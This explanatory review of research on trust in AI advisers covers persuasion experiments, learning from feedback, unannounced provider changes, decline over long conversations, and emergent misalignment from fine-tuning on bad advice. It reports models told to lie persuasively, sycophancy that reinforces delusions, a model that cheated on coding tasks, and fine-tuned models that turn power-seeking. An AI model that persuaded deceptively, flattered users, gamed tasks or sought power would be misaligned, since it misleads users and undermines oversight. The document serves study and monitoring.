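People distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. Assuming the advice pushed nobody toward the opposite choice, good advice corrected about two-thirds of the mistakes people would have made alone (24 of 36), while bad advice reversed a little under half of their correct choices (29 of 64). Some participants had probably worked out the fees and rejected the bad advice. But most people chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it.

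These figures also imply that if a chatbot promoted the better fund 95% of the time, about 85% of people would choose correctly, compared with 64% without advice. If it was right only about 55% of the time, people would do no better than without advice. The argument that following advice is usually sensible therefore holds up well for a reasonably accurate adviser, even when people are poor at spotting its mistakes, but it fails when someone else decides what the adviser promotes.

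Greubel and colleagues also told some participants that the chatbot was their bank's and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors therefore had good reason to doubt the advice, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as when they believed it was neutral.

Human advisers working for a commission had less influence than the bank's chatbot. When promoting the better fund, the chatbot led 9.9 percentage points more people to it than untrained human advisers did, and the difference was 13.6 points when they promoted the worse fund. The gap was smaller for people who worked as financial advisers, but the chatbot still had more influence. The chatbot and the humans used similar arguments, such as pointing to the fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. An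 AI system that rated the transcripts scored the chatbot's messages as more persuasive. These ratings accounted for much of the difference in influence but did not indicate whether the promoted fund was the better one.

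## Do people learn from experience how far to rely on an assistant?

Most experiments on AI advice test people once, with an adviser they have never used before. At home, people use the same assistant repeatedly, so they could in principle learn how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do. People learned when they found out the right answer after each conversation. Otherwise, they followed an assistant that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right.

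### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two options, and many were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a sourdough starter doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants had to say when the jar was half full (day 9). In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

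Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for one of the two answers as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), while others received no feedback.

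The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
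| 3: AI, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### With and without feedback

The 123 psychology students in Experiment 1 all received feedback. They followed the always-right assistant clearly more than the always-wrong one. The differences between the half-right assistant and each of the other two were smaller and could be due to chance. The students had therefore learned something, but 61% still followed an assistant that had been wrong all four times.

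This is partly because the students were unsure about the test question. Their confidence averaged 21%, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the fourth conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the always-wrong assistant persuaded only 35% of the students it contradicted.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback, and the effect of the track record disappeared. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 addressed this by randomly assigning which of its 420 students received feedback. It also made the assistant's task harder, since it had to talk students out of the correct answer they had been most confident about. The result was the same. With feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded 67% of students and the always-wrong one 21%.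 Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten had told participants how their decisions turned out, and none had randomized whether participants got this feedback. When an AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone, although that estimate is also compatible with no benefit. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

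In Experiment 3, learning also had a downside. Everyone began the fifth conversation with the right answer. An assistant with a perfect record talked 67% of the people who had seen that record confirmed out of their answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Feedback protected people from a bad assistant but made them more likely to accept a good one's first mistake. This may be an acceptable trade-off if a good assistant rarely makes mistakes.

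About half the students in Experiment 3 saw only one line stating the assistant's answer. These hints persuaded 17% of people overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. A good record made hints more persuasive too, and this effect was not significantly smaller than in conversation. People seem to have learned how far to trust the assistant's answers, much as they would a weather app's forecasts, rather than built up a relationship with it. In conversation, its arguments also made its advice more persuasive, whatever its record.

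### AI and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared AI with human advisers. Of the American adults recruited online, 263 made the decisions and others played the adviser. The AI was now GPT-5, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people's final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly.

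A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

These humans, however, were other participants who had just attempted the same puzzles, not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a partner that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Someone who hears a bad argument for a right answer may think it was right by luck. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot's advice over a doctor's.

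### Learning without feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something even without feedback, because earlier studies of human advisers had found that they could. In one of these studies, *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people saw two boxes for less than a fifth of a second and judged which contained more dots. They then heard the recorded voice of one of four virtual advisers, two of whom were right 80% of the time and two 60%. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even among the half of participants who never learned whether an individual judgement was correct.

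A person can do this by noticing how often the adviser agrees with them. Suppose the person is right a share *a* of the time, the adviser is right a share *b* of the time, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better adviser in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases, and with the worse one in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. The difference is small, but people heard each adviser about 100 times. They can also learn faster by giving more weight to cases where they feel sure. If someone is certain that the left box has more dots, an adviser who chooses the other box is probably wrong.

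Participants in the chatbot experiments could not use this method. The first four questions were ones they had answered with high confidence, two correctly and two incorrectly, so an always-right assistant and an always-wrong one each agreed with them twice. They could identify the bad assistant only by the quality of its arguments. The questions also had just two options, so the assistant could not give an absurd answer. Jones and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on the dates of historical events, in which an adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would have revealed their ignorance.

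People's confidence was an unusually poor guide to whether they were right on the puzzles, where 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A nurse or an experienced cook who asks a chatbot about their own work will catch more of its errors. People may therefore learn more without feedback in daily life than these experiments suggest.

But Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who judge an adviser by agreement overrate advisers who share their mistakes. A sycophantic assistant would seem reliable to almost everyone, including people who are wrong.

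### Doubts that don't change behaviour

People sometimes noticed that an assistant performed poorly and followed it anyway. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, students rated how often their assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-right assistant scored 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Yet about 90% of students switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation, regardless of which assistant they had. In Experiment 1, students rated how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just followed it.

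Students also showed signs of doubt in the first four conversations. Among those in Experiment 3 who talked to the assistant without feedback, it won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. These students resisted many false claims as they came up, but were no warier of the assistant in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A parent might likewise reject a chatbot's odd remark about teething and still accept its next answer about fever.

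People who were confident in the right answer resisted false claims more easily. Pooling the four experiments, the researchers estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when people were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point when they were 50% confident. People who ask for advice are more often unsure than confident. Those who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

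People often don't change their opinion of an AI, even after feedback on its advice. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had an AI's help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases they gave the same figure as before. Some may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, so this doesn't prove that they learned nothing. They were more likely to change the figure when the result had surprised them.

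Users' own accounts are just as mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* is a 2025 interview-style study of people's experiences with facts invented by chatbots. In it, 49% said these experiences had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted chatbots slightly less, and 31% said they trusted them much less. Unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that people failed to learn, because some already expected errors. One described having "Great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism".

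### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had also expected them to be wary until it had proved itself. In Experiment 4, the AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant rise. The researchers conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

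A sensible person who started out optimistic would behave in much the same way. Biswas and colleagues compare people's beliefs with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures:

new belief = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures)

Here *p* is the share of answers a person initially expects to be right, and *S* is how firmly they hold that expectation, measured as a number of answers already checked. Suppose someone starts with *p* = 80% and *S* = 10, as if they had already seen eight right answers out of ten. Four more right answers raise their estimate to (8 + 4) / 14 = 86%, while four wrong ones would lower it to 8 / 14 = 57%. The right answers change the estimate less (6 points versus 23) because the person already expected most answers to be right.

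The example also makes the 61% in Experiment 1 seem more reasonable. A student who still believes after four errors that the assistant is right 57% of the time could reasonably follow it when they have no idea of the answer, because 57% is better than a coin toss. But if the starting belief carried only as much weight as two past answers, four errors would reduce it to 1.6 / 6 = 27%, and the student should choose the opposite of what the assistant recommended. Students who had used chatbots for years may have started with a firm belief.

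In Experiment 3, the always-right assistant persuaded far more people with feedback than without it, so confirmed successes probably built reliance when there was room for it to grow. "Lost rather than gained" is therefore also a little too strong. Trust can also rise during use without anyone confirming that the AI is right. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that people's trust in an AI writing assistant rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each exchange, while their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. Seeing a paragraph they like may be enough to raise writers' trust.

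Older research on simpler algorithms is consistent with high expectations that fall after errors. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people.

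*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) seems to have found that experience can make people less willing to rely on a better forecaster. In one of its five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not put them off their own judgement in the same way. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 and their own $1.38.

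Logg and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose a human. The aversion appeared only after people had seen it make mistakes. Feedback can therefore lead people to drop an imperfect adviser for a worse one. This may happen less with chatbots than with statistical models, because chatbots can argue for their answers. In Experiment 4, an AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded 55% of people, about as many as a human who had always been right.

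### Mistaken or misleading?

Whenever the adviser gave wrong advice in these experiments, it did so because the researchers had told it to. Participants could not distinguish this from ordinary error. In Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the assistant had made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 for the always-wrong assistant, and 4.9 on both questions for the half-right assistant.

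How a person should respond to an assistant's errors depends on whether they are accidental. If an assistant accidentally gets medicine doses wrong, it makes sense to check doses and keep using it for other things. If it is steering people towards a product, its errors will occur where they help to promote that product, and it will support them with the most convincing arguments it can produce. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake signs of steering for simple errors and not be cautious enough.

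The students had little evidence to judge by. Their best clue was the adviser's record, since an adviser who guesses between two options has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting four in a row wrong. An unbroken run of wrong answers suggests that the adviser knows the right answer and avoids it. Outside a laboratory, an assistant built to mislead would probably be right most of the time, so users would not have this clue.

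### How far the results carry over

The first three experiments used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used a broader group, but everyone in it received feedback, so the finding that people don't learn without feedback comes only from the student experiments. Nobody in these four experiments earned money for correct answers. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment made people more careful but did not stop them from following bad advice.

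The questions may matter more than the participants. Few people care whether a helium balloon moves forwards or backwards in an accelerating car, and people may give up such opinions more easily than opinions about their marriage or health. The adviser was also unusual because it was instructed to defend one answer, whereas an ordinary assistant may correct itself when challenged. GPT-4.5 sometimes corrected itself despite its instructions, and it gave up in more than half of the conversations in which it had to defend the wrong answer to the sourdough puzzle. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had dropped that puzzle and several others that were hard to defend.

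Five short conversations in one sitting are also very different from years of use. Someone who consults an assistant every day has many more chances to notice a contradiction, or to hear from a pharmacist that it was wrong. The experiments tested only perfect feedback and no feedback, while most everyday advice comes with something in between.

### Which advice gives feedback

Jones and colleagues say ordinary feedback falls short when it comes late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never comes. Berger and colleagues likewise expect people to learn when feedback is accurate and quick, and to struggle when it is noisy or delayed. The speed and accuracy of feedback vary greatly across everyday requests for advice.

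| Advice | When the result appears | What makes it hard to read | Chance to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fix for broken code | Within minutes | The program may run but have a hidden security flaw | Good |
| A recipe | The same evening | Food can taste fine and still be unsafe | Good for taste, poor for safety |
| Care for a feverish baby | Within days | Most babies recover whatever the parent does | Poor |
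| A job application | After weeks | It depends on the other applicants | Poor |
| A diet | After months | Exercise, illness and lapses also affect weight | Poor |
| An investment | After years | Luck and the market affect the outcome | Very poor |
| A quarrel with a partner | Perhaps never | Nobody sees how a different reply would have gone | Very poor |

Getting code fixes from an assistant is most like the experiments with feedback, because a programmer can run the program, see whether the error message has gone, and do this twenty times in a day. But this tests only what the programmer can see.

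Customers can learn little about an investment adviser's skill from a few years of results. Suppose one adviser's picks beat the market in 60% of years through skill, and another's do so in 50% by luck alone. Over five years, the skilled adviser has a 68% chance of beating the market in at least three, and the lucky one has a 50% chance. A customer who began with no idea which adviser they had, and saw at least three good years after having their money at stake for five, should be only 58% sure that it was the skilled one (0.68 / (0.68 + 0.50)).

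Advice about a quarrel can produce a quick reaction, such as an angry reply to a message that a chatbot drafted. But the reply doesn't show whether a gentler message would have worked or whether the argument would have happened anyway. If users follow advice to break off contact, they may also never see the other person's reaction, which might have shown that the advice was wrong.

People may also carry trust from one kind of task to another. Someone whose assistant has fixed their code and improved their cooking has good evidence about code and cooking, but may take it as evidence about pensions too. Biswas and colleagues note that users who see an AI do well may expect more of it in later tasks, even very different ones. A good record does not protect users when the next answer is wrong. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, the assistant that had always been right until then argued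 for a false answer with 24 of the students, and 23 accepted it.

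## How can an assistant's advice drift toward danger?

An assistant's good record is a poor guide to its current advice if the assistant has since changed. The company that runs it can alter it, its replies can get worse over a long conversation, and training can have unintended harmful side effects. Researchers have documented the first two in products that the public uses, while evidence for the third comes mostly from experiments. Some assistants have also become safer, and users may be no more likely to hear about those changes.

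### What a provider can change

A chatbot has several layers, and its provider (the company that runs it) can change any of them. The table shows how a change to each could affect the reply about the ten-week-old baby.

| Layer | What it is | A change that could affect the fever reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds | A new version prefers short answers and drops the exception for young babies |
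| System prompt | Standing instructions that the user doesn't see | A new instruction to be reassuring weakens the warning |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block or replace risky messages | A looser filter lets a bad reply through |
| Routing | The rule that decides which of several models answers | A cheaper model gets the question at busy times |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works on a problem before it answers | The model stops before it has taken the baby's age into account |

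In each case the parent would see a fluent reply without the instruction to call 111, and no sign that a layer had changed. Providers can also use these layers to make advice safer. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, for example, describes how OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much nine providers disclose about such changes. They asked up to 29 questions about each provider and awarded up to 37 points. The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. Meta had the fewest points, with 8, and OpenAI the most, with 23.

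Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one it had tested. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had evaluated, but outsiders still had to trust that this version was the one running. Seven of the providers had a comparable public chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version of the model it used. Eight kept a public log of changes, but only two flagged the changes that mattered for safety.

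The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a provider's assistant has become more dangerous. One person did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Verification is lacking but technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each model version a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later check that the version hasn't changed.

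A layer can also change without the provider's approval. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. The official explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third, so the reported tampering came from insiders rather than the outside criminals people might imagine.

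### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that a provider hasn't announced. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x" over and over and record the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of its reply. They then compare two periods:

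*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Suppose two tokens average −0.50 and −1.20 in spring, and −0.52 and −1.50 in autumn. *S* is then (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers shuffle the spring and autumn readings together many times and count how often the shuffled readings differ by at least that much by chance.

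Researchers checked 189 APIs, the connections through which software developers use a model, every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two older methods. But the method needs probabilities that only 23% of the connections on one large marketplace return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the model's text and looks for prompts whose answers shift after even a tiny change to the model.

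These methods can detect a change, but not whether advice has become safer or more dangerous. Either a new model or new hardware can trigger them.

### Same name, different behaviour

Researchers have to repeat the same test to find out how a model's behaviour has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked GPT-4.1 in September 2025 how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university, and repeated the test a year later with the same prompts and the same dated model name. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The study couldn't establish what had changed in the system under that name. Three other models from the first round were no longer available in the same way, and providers' stated notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months.

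Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much larger change in a setting closer to personal advice. They had another AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas and talk to ChatGPT for 20 turns from each of 14 openings. Graders counted ChatGPT's harmful behaviours, such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion or giving harmful advice, and its helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

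The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025 and compared the results with those an earlier project had obtained through the same API in mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the balance had reversed by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing is less likely to explain the reversal.

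The change may not have been secret, because the model's name in the API ended in "latest", and a provider can point such a name at a newer version. The comparison also used only 14 conversations per date, graded by an AI. It doesn't show that people who used the ChatGPT app saw the same reversal, because the app and the API behaved differently. In October, ChatGPT-5 was somewhat less safe in the app than through the API, while ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app.

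A user could have noticed some of this, since flattery and suggestions to seek help are visible in the replies. But someone who started using ChatGPT-5 in August would have had no October replies to compare with the ones they were getting.

Over a longer period, delusional behaviour in OpenAI's models, such as endorsing a user's false belief, rose and then fell. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. They replayed each conversation up to one of the person's messages, let a different model write the next reply, and used an AI judge to check it for harmful behaviour. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of the judgements. This rose to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. When the person talked about self-harm or violence,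 GPT-4 Turbo discouraged it 13.2% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong. Comparing the versions is more informative, since every model replied to the same messages. The comparison also shows that newer versions aren't always safer, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

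### Decline within a conversation

An assistant's advice can also get worse during a conversation while every layer stays the same. A chatbot normally writes each reply by processing the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Its mistakes and the user's hints about the answer they want therefore become part of the input for later replies.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

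Moore and colleagues found a similar effect. When they added 350 more of the person's earlier messages and replies to the start of the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Other effects were smaller or absent. For GPT-5.4, every 100 additional messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

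In ordinary medical conversations, advice can get worse much sooner. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used 238 conversations from a forum where verified doctors answer patients, and put each patient's questions to five models in order. Another AI graded the models' answers against the doctors', giving full marks only if an answer included every warning the doctor had given. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Across the five models, the share of wrong answers roughly tripled.

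After one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model. Early errors may have led to later ones, but errors would cluster in conversations about harder medical problems anyway. Follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones. Still, a patient who judges a chatbot by its first answer may expect too much of its third. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) similarly found in *TAF-MED* that a safe first reply about medication did not guarantee safe replies to the next two messages. They used 500 scenarios about people who had said they would treat themselves.

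### Wrong but still coherent

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether models' replies get worse as a conversation grows longer. Three models took part in 100-turn dialogues. Each turn included a change, such as to a budget or a warehouse's stock, and a question about it. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions did not get harder.

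The replies gave little sign that accuracy was falling. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08 over the dialogue, while its score for logical coherence only fell from 0.54 to 0.47. When the researchers asked for the same reply several times, the versions were more alike later in the dialogue, with similarity rising from 0.94 to 0.98. Someone who asked again to check would therefore probably have got much the same wrong answer.

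A parent might run into this problem if they reported each dose of a child's fever medicine in one long chat and then asked for the total. A wrong total would look just like a right one. The parent could catch it by adding up the doses, but a mistake about the order of symptoms would be harder to check.

When the models received a correct summary of the current situation in place of the full conversation, they got 65% to 71% of the later questions right. The summary also made the text much shorter and removed old information, so this result does not show that the models' own replies caused the collapse. In a separate experiment with 48 maths problems, which better isolated the effect of those replies, GPT-4o-mini solved 90% when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies.

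All the models in the long dialogues were small or old by late 2026, and the tasks were bookkeeping rather than advice. Even the hardest questions were too easy to test a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Leading assistants may therefore stay reliable for much longer, but the experiment can't show how long.

### Why conversations go wrong, and how some get safer

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found a stronger explanation for conversations that turn dangerous than flattery, the best-known one. In its model of delusional conversations, the influence of a chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones did more to sustain the delusion than the influence of user and chatbot on each other. Once a chatbot has agreed that strangers are sending someone coded messages, it tends to keep agreeing. Users have little reason to see this consistency as a warning sign, because it normally makes advice easier to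 follow.

Users can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that when a user kept raising other possibilities in a health conversation, models held less firmly to their first answer. They also became worse at recognising the correct explanation when the user suggested it. A parent who asks "but couldn't it just be teething?" three times, perhaps only out of anxiety, could get a different answer to the same facts. The parent could see the change by scrolling back, but may take it for a better-informed opinion.

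*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes conversations in which the model moved away from its usual role as a helpful assistant and then reinforced delusions or encouraged isolation. Sometimes the user pushed for this shift, but in other cases the subject of the conversation led to it. The researchers could measure the shift in the model's internal activity, and limiting that activity reduced the harmful replies. The conversations were case studies in which a researcher or another AI played the user, so they don't show how often this happens.

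Conversations don't always get less safe as they go on. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 rarely suggested it at first but did so increasingly often, peaking near the end. The two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, so an average would not have shown the improvement.

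OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further progress, with updates improving safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. ChatGPT can now also keep short notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations. The company measured these gains on its own deliberately difficult tests and did not give the starting rates, so the share of conversations that still go wrong is unknown. The work also covers only self-harm and violence, so it would do little for a parent's long chat about a fever.

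### Training on bad advice

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A health company might use medical questions and answers. Bad examples are likely to make the model give bad medical advice. Surprisingly, they can also make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Researchers first found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code, some of which then asserted that AI should enslave humanity.

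*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that training a model on ordinary bad advice has the same effect. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained models on right answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. Wrong advice in any of the fields made models misaligned more broadly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the training data is most likely to miss them.

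*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same examples do not cause comparable harm, so extra training alone doesn't explain the drift. One explanation is that the model learns to act like a character who would give bad advice, and that character behaves badly elsewhere too. Another is that training on the harmful examples weakens the good behaviour that earlier safety training put in place.

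Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much bad advice in training it takes to make a model's advice drift toward danger. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, each on 6,000 medical questions, with a varying share of subtly harmful answers, and then asked them 240 new medical questions. One model, Qwen, can reason before it answers, with an option to switch this off, while the other, Llama, has no such setting.

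| Harmful share of the training answers | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful advice: Qwen, reasoning off | Harmful advice: Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% | – |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | – |
| 75% | 2% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% | 40% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% | 53% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the AI that labelled the answers flagged only 77% of answers known to be harmful. With 75% bad training data, Qwen seemed almost unaffected when it reasoned first, but gave harmful advice 42% of the time when it didn't. A provider could test such a model with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and later shorten the reasoning to save money, exposing users to dangerous advice.

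The harm also spread beyond medicine. Kaplan asked whether the models would seek more resources, access or influence than a task needed. With reasoning off, Qwen gave the safe answer 88% of the time after training on correct advice, and 45% after training on harmful advice. Of all the evidence, this result most resembles the feared case of an AI that acquires aims of its own. But the questions were hypothetical, and there was little sign of concealed intentions, since fewer than 2% of Qwen's replies with reasoning on combined bad reasoning with a good answer.

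A user would find the effect hard to see in a single reply. In a chat about fever, a subtly wrong dose would not stand out the way a demand for power would.

### How likely this is outside the laboratory

In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the models on bad advice, and none of the studies documents a public assistant that became broadly harmful this way. A company would be unlikely to train a model on thousands of harmful answers by accident. Kaplan cites a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks during training and became misaligned in other ways, but that was also an experiment.

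Developers have some ways to prevent the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually prevented misalignment while keeping more than 90% of what the model had learned about its task. Bad medical advice was the exception, because the misalignment appeared early, as the model learned the task. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, and five of six models showed almost no wider harm. The sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. Starting with a safer model seems to offer little protection. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), such models still became misaligned after training on bad advice.

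It is less clear whether bad examples in a conversation can have a similar effect. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, as though Qwen had written them. Qwen gave no harmful answers to the 194 medical questions it answered, but it ran out of space on the other 46. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work in which bad medical examples in the prompt were enough to cause misalignment. The results may differ partly because Kaplan ran the 100-exchange test only with reasoning on, which had hidden most of the effects of training.

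Training on good examples can also make a model less safe. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31 points. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirming. If they hold up, a company could weaken a model's safeguards even by carefully fine-tuning it on sound medical answers, which is a more likely accident than training it on thousands of dangerous answers.

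### How small a change a test can detect

A model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next, so two test results can differ even when nothing has changed. Kaplan therefore tests each model twice, uses the difference between the two rounds to measure how much results vary by chance, and counts a change as drift only if it clearly exceeds that variation. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the comparison. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many questions.

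Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also look for drift there. These readings are sensitive but can mislead. Training Qwen on correct advice moved its reading for power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, although the correct advice had not made the model's behaviour less safe.

Rare failures are the hardest to track from outside. A tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model to establish that its rate of harmful answers has risen from 0.4% to 0.9%, but only about 70 from each to establish a rise from 5% to 20%. Someone who asked an assistant one question a day would need 11 years to collect 4,000 replies and ten weeks to collect 70, and would also have to know which of them were harmful.

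## Do users notice when advice changes for the worse?

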